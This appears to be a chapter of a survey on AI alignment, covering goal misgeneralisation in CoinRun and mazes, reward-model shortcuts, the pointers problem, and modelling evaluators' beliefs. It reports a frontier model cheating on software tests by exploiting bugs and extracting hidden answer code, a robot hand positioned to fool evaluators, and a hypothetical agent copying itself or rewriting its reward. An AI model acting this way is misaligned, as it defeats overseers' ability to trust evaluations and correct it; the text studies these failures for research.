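Even when its reward is correct, an agent can also learn to pursue something that only correlates with that reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. They trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. When they tested it on levels with the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

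Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent stays competent in the new situation but behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal. They contrast this with a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. Like Marklund and colleagues, they consider an agent that competently pursues a wrong goal more dangerous than an incompetent one.

Reward misidentification and goal misgeneralisation need different fixes. The spinning robot scored high on the reward it trained on, but that reward was wrong, so a better reward model would help. The CoinRun agent trained on a correct reward, and it scores low on that same reward once the coin moves. The same ambiguity underlies both failures. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" agree on every training level, just as the distance and the signed position agree on every spoon in front of the face.

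Langosco and colleagues ran further tests to find out what the agent had learned. The agent has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. On 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimate was highest near the end, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The coin normally lies next to a wall, so they also built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate was highest at the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through it all 114 times. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, so examining the critic alone would have been misleading about what the agent would do.

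Success rates can also overstate how well an agent has learned the intended goal. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and the agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the levels. A character that made random moves to the right, with some jumps, collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

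Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in mazes. A simulated mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner in training still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line was given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. The training data doesn't show whether the goal was defined by colour or shape, so either choice is wrong only if it differs from what the designer intended.

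In a game where keys open chests and only opening chests gives reward, the agent learned to collect keys. When keys became plentiful, it gathered far more than it needed, even though this only delayed its reward. The reward was correct, but the agent treated a means as an end. Langosco and colleagues expect learned proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they use simpler features or because the agent achieves them more often, as it did with collecting keys when chests were hard to open.

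### How many informative cases training needs

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the CoinRun failure by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study with a similar title, moved the coin only within the rightmost fifth of the level, and the agent then learned to collect coins anywhere. In the maze, by contrast, the mouse kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

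Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* why a few informative levels may not be enough. Suppose the agent's score on a level runs from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in a fraction α of the training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner gets a perfect score when the cheese is there and loses at most 1 point when it isn't, so its average loss is at most α. Training never finds the exact best policy, so suppose it may stop at any policy whose average score is within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, the corner-seeking agent counts as fully trained.

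The loss can be much larger after training. If a fraction β of the new levels have the cheese elsewhere and the agent loses more than C on each, it loses more than β × C on average. For example, suppose α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.8. The agent loses at most 0.01 points per level during training, which is too little for training to correct, and more than 0.72 per level afterwards. The theorem shows that training can leave such an agent uncorrected. Whether training produces one depends on which goals are easier for the network to learn.

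Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three simple grid games. In two of them, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, about 1% was enough, so the 2% figure from CoinRun does not apply to every game.

One remedy is to change which levels the agent trains on. An agent's regret on a level is the gap between its score and the best possible score there. During training, an adversary (a program that selects levels) searches for the levels with the most regret and presents them more often. A corner-seeking agent has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so it trains on more and more of those levels. A perfect cheese-seeker has no regret on any level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. An agent within ε of that minimum therefore scores at most ε below the best possible on average,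 however the mix of levels changes.

In the game with cheese in the corner, every version of the method worked when 1% of the levels were informative, but ordinary training failed. The most flexible version could also edit levels. Given the exact best score for each level, it worked in all three games at every nonzero proportion tested, down to one level in 100,000. Exact best scores are rarely available in real training, and when this version had to estimate them in the game with keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary training. If no training level separated the two goals, the method could succeed only when its edits could create such levels.

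The remedy assumes that the reward is reliable on the rare levels. CoinRun's reward is, because the program can always detect whether the character has touched the coin. But a robot that learned a reward based on the spoon's signed position would count a spoon behind the head as a success. It would therefore have little regret there, and the adversary would find nothing to correct. Searching for difficult cases can teach an agent to pursue a correct reward, but it can't fix a wrong one unless somebody judges the new cases.

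### More data and larger models

More data of the same kind helps with some of these errors. One could object that the experiments are small, and that more data and larger networks would remove the errors altogether. Tien and colleagues trained reward models on 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons.

| Comparisons | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 0.040 | 0.057 | 0.000 |
| 7,140 | 0.053 | 0.437 | 0.003 |
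| 52,326 | 0.100 | 0.603 | 0.013 |

The figures are success rates. With 67 times as many comparisons, the feeding robot improved a great deal, but the other two barely improved. In the reaching task, the robot trained on the largest dataset earned the lowest true reward of the three, although it touched the target slightly more often. CoinRun shows the limit of adding data more clearly. According to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, agents with enough levels and training time learn to play nearly perfectly on all its standard levels. The coin is at the far right of every one of those levels, so even a billion of them would not show an agent whether the goal is to get the coin or to reach the end of the level.

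Varied data can separate the reasons people approve from spurious correlations, which are links with approval that hold in the data but are not why people approve. The effort this takes depends on who has to label the data. Moving a coin in a game takes almost none, but for a robot in a home, somebody has to think of the informative situation, create it and judge what happens. Bobu and colleagues call raw observations impractical because of this labour. Without it, a robot may learn the spurious correlations.

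Comparisons are a slow way to supply this information. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) note in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* that each comparison gives at most one bit. A learner choosing among a million candidate objectives would need about 20 comparisons even if each one ruled out half of the remaining candidates. A comparison on which all the candidates agree rules out none. In their example, a person teaches a robot to pick up a box big enough for toys and always prefers a large red box to a small blue one. When the robot later sees a large blue box and a small red one, it may choose the small red one.

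Hwang and colleagues have the person add a short reason, such as "because it picks up the large box". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the reward model's internal space, and training makes the differences along that direction account for the preference. In tests that included swapping the colours, this made the learned reward up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives they tried. The method needs someone to state the right reason, but a sentence is much cheaper than a new set of boxes. (Other systems ask the person which feature she meant.)

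Unlabeled data can also help. In the 2023 replication of CoinRun, an agent that continued learning on the levels with moved coins, without reward information there, reportedly learned the correct goal. Such data can show that two features don't always occur together, but not which one people care about, so the method has to assume which one matters.

People can also judge the machine's new behaviour as it appears, which is how Christiano and colleagues fixed the endless Pong volleys. Tien and colleagues tried a version of this on their own tasks. They ran 50 rounds of comparisons, each including 10 new recordings from the current robot. The reward models remained accurate, but the robots still performed poorly. They call this test preliminary, and it doesn't overturn the success in Pong, but it shows that adding new comparisons doesn't always fix the problem. They also tried penalising the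 robot for straying from the recorded behaviour, and it performed even worse because it found ways to exploit the penalty too.

Some cases that would correct a learned objective are too dangerous to wait for. Byrnes, in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, considers agents that choose plans using a learned estimate of value. Training brings this estimate close to the reward in situations the agent has met, but an inventive plan leads to situations it hasn't. The reward corrects the estimate only after a plan turns out badly, which is too late if the plan was to copy the agent to another computer or rewrite its reward function. Byrnes is arguing about powerful future agents that learn mainly by reinforcement, and he offers no experiment. He counts the friendly behaviour of today's language models as some real evidence in their favour.

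Tien and colleagues' results on network size are weak evidence about language models, which are vastly larger and have already learned from a great deal of text. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) includes a more relevant test, in which a reward model for language had to find the odd one out among five foods, four from one category and one from another. If the four matching foods in training are always fruit, the model can get every answer right by picking the food that isn't a fruit. On puzzles built around other categories, the model often scored about 20%, the same as guessing, probably because it had learned this shortcut. A model also trained on unlabelled puzzles from the new categories learned the intended rule. The result shows that reward models for language can learn such shortcuts, but because the task was artificial, it doesn't show how often they do so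 in practice.

In ordinary use, the shortcuts include the length and style of an answer, according to *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026). *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that preference data at best partly reveal which features cause approval. The most advanced models also go through several stages of training, each with its own objective. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore trains agents on one goal object and then another, and tests how well their training history predicts what they will pursue in unfamiliar surroundings.

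Making a scorer more capable does not by itself make it match what its designers intended. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, but over 270 hours if it counts as success. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies, such as extracting hidden source code that contains the expected answer. METR considers neither figure robust, and the gap between them doesn't show why the model cheated. A flawed training reward or a misgeneralised goal could lead to cheating, and METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how often it occurs.

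## Human concepts and the machine's model of the world

A robot and its owner would measure the distance between a cup and a laptop in the same way, but most of what people care about is harder to measure. The owner wants the robot to steer clear of the laptop so that the laptop keeps working, which matters to her because it holds a report her colleagues are waiting to read. A camera records only light, while the owner infers that the grey object on the table is a laptop, that it works, and that somebody is waiting for the report.

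Each of these is a latent variable, a quantity that someone infers using a model of the world but never observes directly. If people's values depend on latent variables in their own models, a machine that learns those values also has to learn what the variables correspond to. The machine's model may divide the world differently and may have no counterpart for some human concepts.

### Wanting the thing itself

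In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) imagines a machine that shows a person snapshots of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in a country she rarely hears about. Nobody can examine a whole world, so she looks at a few snapshots, sees no sign of the genocide and ranks this world equal to a similar one without it. For some other worlds, the snapshots happen to include news coverage of mass graves, and she ranks those worlds low. Her rankings fit the rule that mass killing is bad when it appears in the news. A machine that optimises this rule has a reason to keep killings out of the news but not to prevent them.

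The rankings report her estimate of how good each world is, but she wants the world to be good whether or not she can tell. To separate the two, Wentworth models a person as someone who chooses the action a that maximises

E[u(X) | do(a)]

Here X stands for all the variables in her model of the world, u is her utility function, and the whole expression is the utility she expects if she takes action a. The value u(X) is how good things really are, and she may never learn it. For example, someone can hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out whether it's true.

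A laptop owner's behaviour depends only on her estimate of whether the laptop works. Suppose she values a working laptop at 100 and a broken one at 0, and judges by looking. In her experience (the figures are invented), laptops that look dry work 98% of the time and laptops that look wet work 40% of the time. A reward of 98 for a dry-looking laptop and 40 for a wet-looking one then leads to the same choices as her real utility, as long as laptops look dry for the usual reasons. But a robot that spills coffee into the keyboard and wipes the keys dry still receives 98, even if the laptop is broken.

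The same construction works for any utility function u. Averaging u over everything the person cannot see gives a function of only her observations and actions, and this function produces exactly the same behaviour as u. This is a case of the partial identifiability that Skalse and colleagues describe, and it arises even if the person is perfectly rational. Behaviour reveals even less about how much she values things she cannot affect. Wentworth points out that he values the happiness of people he will never meet, although none of his choices affect it.

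The machine could instead describe the actions it might take and ask the person to rank them. According to Wentworth, this would work for an ideal reasoner with an accurate model of the world and unlimited computing power. Real people cannot trace all the consequences of an action, and their models might mislead them even if they could. Some actions are also missing from a person's model. For example, someone who lived before modern biology could hardly give an informed answer about genetic engineering.

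People care about laptops and other people, and they had values long before anyone knew about atoms. Even with a complete record of every atom in a room, which would determine whether a laptop there works, the machine would still have to work out which arrangements of atoms count as the things people care about. Some of those things may not exist. Wentworth gives the example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy. Making her believe that they are happy would not give her what she wants, but there are no ghosts for the machine to help.

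Wentworth calls this the pointers problem, because a person's latent variables seem to her to point at real things in the world. The problem is to find what, if anything, these variables correspond to in the world or in another agent's model, and to define "correspond". He thinks many concepts do have a counterpart. Trees form a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and even an alien could notice that examining one tree gives information about others. It is a separate hypothesis that trained machines tend to arrive at the same concepts as people. When a concept has no counterpart, a machine that reasons with the person's model inherits her mistakes about the world, but if it uses a more accurate model, the things she values may have no meaning in it.

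### Choosing an ontology

An ontology is the set of things and properties an agent uses to model the world. A simple formal version has four parts: the possible states of the world, the probability of starting in each, a rule for how actions change the state, and a rule for what the agent observes in each state. A learned utility function has to assign numbers to the states or histories of some ontology, either the machine's or the person's.

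Most inverse reinforcement learning scores states as the machine's own model describes them and assumes that the demonstrator plans with the same model. This avoids translating between human and machine concepts, but people act on their own picture of the world. When a person does something unwise because her picture is wrong, the learner has to conclude either that she wanted the result or that she made a mistake. It can easily treat one-off slips as random noise, but to recognise mistakes that follow systematically from a false belief, it needs an account of what she thought was going on. That account amounts to a model of her ontology, which using the machine's model was supposed to make unnecessary.

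The alternative is to express the utility function in the person's ontology. The learner then has to infer together how she pictures the world, what she values in it, and how she turns the two into actions. Many combinations of the three fit the same behaviour. Without a good theory of human thinking, the learner's list of possible ontologies may not include hers.

If the machine succeeds anyway, it could look for plans that her model predicts will turn out well. It can still be useful, because it can search through far more plans than she can, much as a computer can find the answer to a puzzle that she could only check. But it doesn't use anything it knows that she doesn't. If her model gives nanotechnology no effects, it will predict that a plan using nanotechnology accomplishes almost nothing, good or bad.

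To use its own knowledge, the machine has to translate her utility function into its own ontology. Researchers call the search for this translation ontology identification. The translation has to be right almost everywhere, because the machine searches through possible futures for the one that scores highest. If a single terrible future translates into a description she would like, the search may find it, just as the feeding robot found the space behind the patient's head. A machine could probably keep track of diamonds after learning new physics, but autonomy is much harder to translate, because deciding whether someone has been manipulated or persuaded is partly a value judgement, and a model built for prediction might not need the distinction.

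### How serious is the mismatch?

Ghosts are perhaps too easy an example, because a person can want ghosts to be happy if there are any, and a world without ghosts does not frustrate that wish. The problem is harder when much of someone's morality depends on a variable that corresponds to nothing real. A person might justify nearly all her duties by the happiness of ancestors who she believes are watching her. If she became convinced that nobody was watching, she might abandon the duties, keep them for a new reason, or decide that honouring ancestors had always meant something else, and no fact about the world determines which response is correct.

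People revise their concepts and have views about better and worse ways to do so. A machine could try to learn how the person would want it to handle such cases, instead of applying a translation that its designers chose. This seems right, but it gives the machine more to learn, and the person's standards for revising concepts are at least as hard to observe as the concepts themselves.

The dilemma also treats the person's model as fixed, although it changes as she learns. Her utility function might be defined on a rough model that leaves most details open, with a map from each more detailed theory of the world back to that model. When she learns about atoms, the map identifies which arrangements of atoms are tables, so she can still want a table. Her utility function then makes sense under every theory she might come to accept, including ones she has never heard of. Someone still has to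 provide the rough model and the maps, and in the ancestors' case the rough model itself is wrong.

On this approach, the machine adopts the person's starting beliefs as well as her values. If it believed that the moon is made of cheese and she didn't, she could not trust its plans, however well it understood her values. A machine that started from her beliefs would accept any evidence that she would accept if she saw it. It could still do better than she does, because it can observe and compute more. The drawback is that many human beliefs are bad, so the proposal depends on working out which beliefs a person would endorse on reflection.

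People seem to care about what actually happens, even when they could never find out about it. Suppose a woman pays to have her name engraved on a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. Most people in her position would object if the company left the name off, even though nobody could ever discover the mistake. A man might want his friend to be happy, rather than to pretend convincingly, only because he would eventually discover the pretence, but that kind of explanation doesn't work for the engraving.

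In *The AI is the model*, Steiner makes a more basic objection to translating values from one ontology to another. Suppose the machine predicts the world best by tracking atoms, and Charlie wants to go to the gym. No arrangement of atoms is the thing Charlie wants, so to describe him as wanting anything, the machine needs a coarser description that includes Charlie, going and the gym. Steiner holds that no single level of description is the true one. In principle the machine could convert Charlie's wants into a score for every possible history of the world, rather than for single moments, because people care about duration and change. That function would be far too large to build or use, so in practice the planner would have to keep using the coarse description, and training would fit the planner and the description to each other until nobody could separate them. Steiner concludes that the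 whole system would embody human values, so designers should not expect to find them as a separate object inside it.

If he is right, the strong claim made at the start, that features must be explicit enough for a person to inspect, is hard to defend. The weaker claim still holds, because a system that serves Charlie has to respond to whether he gets to the gym. People can still refer to things even if there is no single true level. Suppose a programmer writes a utility function into a robot. An engineer could describe the robot as a set of circuits and find something goal-like in each of them, but "the utility function that the programmer wrote" would still refer to one thing. It is much less clear whether a person's values are that definite, since nobody wrote them down.

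### Shared words

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that a machine that learns to use human words may not learn the human concepts behind them. They draw on the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" and point towards a rabbit. The word might mean a rabbit, an undetached part of a rabbit, or a stage in a rabbit's life, and whatever the speaker does will fit all of these. Rane and colleagues also mention an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to snow in the background.

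Young children think that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. A child and an adult can therefore agree that everyone should get an equal share and still disagree about whether a particular division is fair. A machine that asked them only whether shares should be equal would find no difference in their values.

Quine's argument applies to people as much as to machines, yet people usually understand each other, as Rane and colleagues accept. One person may think of a sweet red apple and another of a sour green one, but they can still talk about apples because their experience of apples is similar enough. So the argument shows that shared words don't guarantee shared concepts, but it doesn't show how often a particular machine's concepts differ from ours.

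A machine might also have the right concept without its training referring to it. Suppose someone trains a machine to maximise how often she presses a button, and promises to press it if the machine designs a fusion generator. The machine's model of the world may include the fact that she wants a safe generator, but the training signal still depends on what she notices before she presses the button.

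### Alice and the bakery

A machine can also misjudge ordinary preferences when its picture of the world differs from the person's. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, describe Alice, who wants a cup of coffee. A family bakery sells delicious coffee and her favourite pastry, while a fast food restaurant has queues, high prices and decent coffee. Alice would go to the bakery whenever she thought she could get there, however far it was. But the bakery is in a closed courtyard that can only be reached through a building, and Alice doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast food restaurant. An observer who assumes she does know will conclude that she prefers fast food.

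Rane and colleagues call Alice's simplified picture of the task a construal. People simplify partly because they lack information and partly because attending to every detail takes effort. In another of their examples, a pedestrian waiting to cross the road stands in a bicycle lane that she hasn't noticed. A learner that assumes she took the lane into account might infer that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

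Standard inverse reinforcement learning estimates how probable each reward function R is, given the path ζ that the person took:

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) · P(R)

To calculate the probability of a path, the learner uses the true rule for how actions change the world, which Rane and colleagues call T. Their alternative also infers the rule T̃ that the person had in mind when she planned:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

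In a worked example with invented figures, Alice makes three trips in different parts of the city. On the first, she can reach both the bakery and the fast-food restaurant by ordinary streets, and she goes to the bakery. On the other two, she can reach the bakery only through an unlocked building, and she goes for fast food. We assume that when she believes she can reach both places, she picks the one she prefers nine times in ten, and that when she believes she can reach only one, she always goes there. The table gives the probability of each choice under four hypotheses.

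| | Trip 1: bakery | Trip 2: fast food | Trip 3: fast food | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the bakery, knows about the buildings | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Prefers the bakery, doesn't know | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Prefers fast food, knows about the buildings | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.081 |
| Prefers fast food, doesn't know | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

A standard learner considers only the rows in which Alice knows about the buildings. If it starts out neutral, it ends up 90% sure that she prefers fast food. A learner that gives all four rows the same initial probability ends up 83% sure that she prefers the bakery.

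Most of the useful information comes from the first trip. Without it, the joint learner puts the chance that she prefers the bakery at about 36%. It hasn't found the right answer, but the standard learner is now 99% sure of the wrong one. The result also depends heavily on how likely ignorance seemed at the start. If the joint learner had thought that only one person in ten was unaware of the buildings, all three trips would have left it 54% sure of the bakery, and if only one in a hundred, 18%. A learner that assumes ignorance too readily makes the opposite mistake and explains away preferences that people really have. (Separating values from other kinds of irrational behaviour is harder still.)

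### The maze experiments

Rane and colleagues tested joint inference in three simulated mazes. Each contained a pink goal, a yellow goal and several large square blocks. The blocks were dark blue and impassable, except that some had a light blue notch that a person could walk through. The simulated demonstrators preferred either pink or yellow, and either understood the notches or treated every block as solid. This gave four kinds of demonstrator and, across the three mazes, twelve paths.

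When the demonstrator understood the notches, both learners did equally well. The hardest case was a demonstrator who preferred pink and didn't understand the notches. In two of the three mazes, reaching the pink goal required using a notch, so she went to the yellow one. The joint learner correctly inferred that she preferred pink, although she had reached it only once. The standard learner inferred with high confidence that she preferred yellow.

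This test was easy in that its designers knew notches were the only thing a demonstrator could overlook, and they built that possibility into the learner. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that such a hard-coded model would clearly be insufficient in real settings, which contain countless more features that a person might or might not have in mind. The learner can infer whether someone overlooked a feature only if that feature is already in its model, so joint inference, like other methods, depends on a good list of features.

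They also showed 100 people replays of the same paths and asked them, in true-or-false questions, whether each demonstrator realised she could walk through the notches and whether she preferred the pink goal.

| Demonstrator | Participants who inferred the preference correctly |
|---|---|
| Understands notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Understands notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Doesn't understand notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
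| Doesn't understand notches, prefers pink | 70% |

The participants' answers about preference correlated at 0.970 with the joint learner's and 0.757 with the standard learner's. Each correlation compares only four pairs of numbers, one for each kind of demonstrator, so the difference is weak evidence. The percentages are more informative. Most people got the hard case right, which the standard learner did not. However, the instructions had told participants that the notches were hard to see, that some people might not be paying attention to them, and that everyone heads for their preferred goal if they think they can reach it. The study therefore shows that people can reason about someone else's construal when they know what she may have missed, but not how often they would think of it unprompted. Even with this help, 30% got the hard case wrong.

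Rane and colleagues give everyday examples of the problem. Some people don't apply for financial support because they have never heard of it, and some shoppers buy an expensive product because they haven't noticed the cheaper one. A recommender system that learned from these choices would infer that the people who didn't apply don't want the money and that the shoppers like high prices.

### What the performance bound establishes

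Rane and colleagues also give a formula, taken from a 2021 paper by Viano and colleagues, that limits how much difference it can make to ignore construals:

difference in performance ≤ γ · |R|max / (1 − γ)² × mismatch

The left side compares two policies on the real task, one from a learner that models the person's construal and one from a learner that doesn't. On the right, γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, and |R|max is the size of the largest reward at any step. The mismatch is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities the person expects and the true ones, measured for the situation and action where her picture is furthest from reality. It is 0 if her picture is perfect and can't exceed 2.

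With γ at 0.9 and |R|max at 1, the formula multiplies the mismatch by 90, so a mismatch of 0.02 gives a limit of 1.8 and a mismatch of 0.2 gives 18. The total discounted reward on such a task always lies between −10 and 10, so two policies can differ by at most 20. A limit of 18 therefore allows almost any difference, and once the mismatch passes about 0.22, the formula rules out nothing. A mismatch of 0.2 is not large, since it arises if a person expects an action to work every time and it really works nine times in ten.

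Alice's mistake is far beyond that point. She thinks a door will stay shut when it would in fact open, which is a mismatch of 2 and gives a limit of 180. One misjudged door is enough to produce this limit because the formula uses the worst case over all situations and actions. When the distant future matters more, the formula stops being informative at even smaller mismatches. With γ at 0.99, it is informative only for mismatches below about 0.02.

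The bound can therefore reassure a designer whose users have an almost perfect picture of the task. It cannot show that ignoring construals does harm, because it is only an upper limit and the actual difference may be small. It also doesn't show which of the two policies is better. Rane and colleagues describe the bound as tight and infer that the risk grows rapidly with the mismatch. Tightness means that the limit cannot be lowered in general, but the difference in ordinary tasks may still be far below it. The evidence that a mismatch does damage in practice comes from the mazes.

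### Mistaken beliefs about the robot

People who write down a reward also rely on their beliefs about the task, including what the robot can do. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) represent a person's expectations as limits on how often the robot should be in particular states, such as never in one state and at least sometimes in another. She then picks a reward that would produce this behaviour if the robot worked as she believes it does. Mechergui and Sreedharan call the reward misspecified if some policy that is optimal for the real robot under that reward breaks one of her expectations.

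In an example from Mechergui and Sreedharan, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, and the robot cannot act after reaching either. A supervisor who has mixed up the switches chooses a reward that makes the robot press the one she believes is safe, and it ends up in the unsafe state. A reward that sent the robot to the safe state would look wrong to her. They use the example to prove that there may be no reward function that meets the person's expectations both in her picture of the robot and in reality. They conclude that it can be a mistake to look for the person's one "true" reward.

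The proof depends on what the robot can be rewarded for. In this framework, the robot earns reward for taking an action in a state, and here the only actions are the two presses. If the supervisor could reward the robot for being in the safe state, she would approve of that reward, and the robot would find the right switch by itself. Her confusion does harm because the reward depends on which switch the robot presses, which she is wrong about, rather than on the outcome, which she and the robot agree on. This is a reason to define the objective using features that describe what the person wants, when such features are available.

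Mechergui and Sreedharan instead have the robot infer the person's expectations from the reward she wrote. Those expectations still apply to the real robot even when the reward, which she based on her own picture of it, does not. The robot asks her questions to narrow down what she had in mind, and it should recognise when it cannot do what she expects. The expectations can also cover outcomes that her reward may omit because she thought them impossible, such as the robot jumping onto the table. The method assumes that the person and the robot describe the world with the same states, or at least that each of the robot's states matches one of hers. This assumption holds for a supervisor who is confused about switches, but it fails for concepts that have no counterpart in the robot's model.

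### What evaluators believe they saw

False beliefs also distort feedback on behaviour that has already happened. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give the example of a robot hand that hasn't grasped a ball but has moved to a position where it looks as if it has. The people judging it believe it is holding the ball, so they approve. If the learner treats their approval as a judgement of what the hand did, it learns that they like hands in that position. If the learner accounts for their false belief, it can learn that they like grasping.

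Lang and Forré describe a belief about behaviour as a belief about its features. An evaluator gives feedback based on the features she thinks the behaviour has, but how good it really is by her standards depends on the features it does have. The table applies this to three behaviours, with invented numbers.

| | Ball is grasped | Evaluator believes it is grasped | Hand overlaps the ball on camera | Her score |
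|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real grasp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hand in front of the ball | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hand elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A learner that doesn't account for her beliefs gives all the weight to the overlap, because it matches her scores exactly. If the learner is instead given what she believed and the fact that she cares only about grasping, it assigns grasping a weight of 1. It then applies this weight to what really happened and correctly scores the deceptive hand at 0.

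The learner usually won't know in advance which features she cares about. If it allows for both grasping and overlap, her scores no longer show which one she values, because in all three cases she believed the ball was grasped exactly when the hand overlapped it. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if no ambiguity of this kind affects how good any behaviour really is. One more case would remove the ambiguity here. If a second camera showed her a gap between the hand and the ball while the first showed them overlapping, a score of 0 would show that she doesn't value overlap. Some ambiguities are harder to remove. For example, a reviewer who never notices security flaws in a program will give the same feedback however much she dislikes them.

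Nobody can write down a real evaluator's features and beliefs exactly, so Lang and Forré propose a weaker requirement, which they call covering. A belief model covers the evaluator's if, for any values she might have, its features can be weighted to reproduce both how good each behaviour really is by her standards and how good she would think it is from what she can see. Its features can differ from hers. In the example, a model with both grasping and overlap covers an evaluator who cares only about grasping, because overlap can have a weight of 0. A model with only overlap does not, because it could reproduce her scores but would give the deceptive hand as high a value as the real grasp.

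If a model covers the evaluator's model and is complete, her feedback is enough to recover how good each behaviour really is. Covering guarantees that the right weights are among those that fit her feedback, and completeness guarantees that all the weights that fit give the same value to the behaviour itself. Adding features makes a model more likely to cover hers but less likely to be complete, because several sets of weights are then more likely to fit her feedback.

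Lang and Forré suggest a practical method that uses the internal features of large pretrained models. A model adapted to judge behaviour as the evaluator does would provide an estimate of what she believed. The learner would fit weights to those beliefs and her feedback, then apply the weights to features of what actually happened. Lang and Forré offer theory but no experiments, so it remains open whether a pretrained model contains the features that evaluators use and can reproduce their mistakes accurately enough. The method also requires knowing how strongly each feature is actually present in a behaviour. This is straightforward for a grasped ball, but for a concept such as autonomy, somebody would first have to say what it corresponds to in the machine's model.

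## Finding missing features and teaching them

Methods for teaching robots new features mostly deal with concrete ones, such as what counts as too close to a laptop, which an owner can demonstrate by moving the robot's arm. She cannot demonstrate autonomy that way. The robot has to detect that its features are inadequate, and a person then has to supply the missing one without spending days on it. To judge whether these methods work, researchers also need a way to measure how well a robot's features match a person's.

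### A score for aligned features

In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu and colleagues define alignment as a score, and the best representation is the one that makes the score as high as possible:

score = −(min over F of Σ ‖Fᵀ·φR(s) − φH(s)‖²) − λ·d

s is a situation, or a short history of situations. The person's representation φH maps what she observes to the features she cares about, and the robot's representation φR maps its sensor readings to a list of d numbers. F is a table of weights that reconstructs each of her features as a weighted sum of the robot's numbers. The squared term measures the error in this reconstruction, Σ adds up the errors over all situations, and the minimum selects the table with the smallest total error. The last term adds a penalty of λ for each number in the robot's representation, because every irrelevant number gives the robot another chance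 to learn a spurious correlation.

In an invented example, a laptop stands in the middle of a table, and a cup can be one step to its left, directly above it or one step to its right. The owner cares only about the cup's distance from the laptop, which is 1, 0 or 1 respectively. One robot records the cup's signed position as −1, 0 or 1. No multiple of these numbers comes close to matching the distances, so the best multiplier is zero, which leaves a total error of 2. The table compares this robot with two others, with λ at 0.1.

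| What the robot records | Error | Charge for size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed position | 2 | 0.1 | −2.1 |
| Distance | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Distance and nine irrelevant numbers | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

The signed position contains everything needed to calculate the distance, as it did for the feeding robot's spoon. It scores badly because calculating distance from position takes more than a weighted sum. Bobu and colleagues restrict F to weighted sums because a more complicated map would need many more labels from the person. The restriction also makes the reward easier to learn. If the person's reward is a weighted sum of her features, and each feature is a weighted sum of the robot's numbers, then her reward is also a weighted sum of those numbers, and the robot has to find only one weight for each number.

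The ranking depends on λ, which the designer chooses. When λ is 0.3, the robot with nine irrelevant numbers scores −3.0 and falls below the robot that gets the distance wrong, which scores −2.3. The score also counts errors in all situations equally, although a machine that optimises a reward may steer towards the few situations where the error is large. The biggest obstacle is that nobody can write down φH for a real person. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no practical way to solve the problem they define. Researchers can still use scores like this one in experiments where they have chosen the "person's" features themselves.

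### What structure costs

Bobu and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers and sorted robot representations by how much structure people build into them. Some robots use raw observations directly. Others use a set of separate features, a graph of objects and their relations (such as a mug on top of a table), or an embedding, which is a short list of numbers that a network learns jointly without anyone assigning a meaning to each. From this comparison, they argue that more structure improves alignment only with more human effort.

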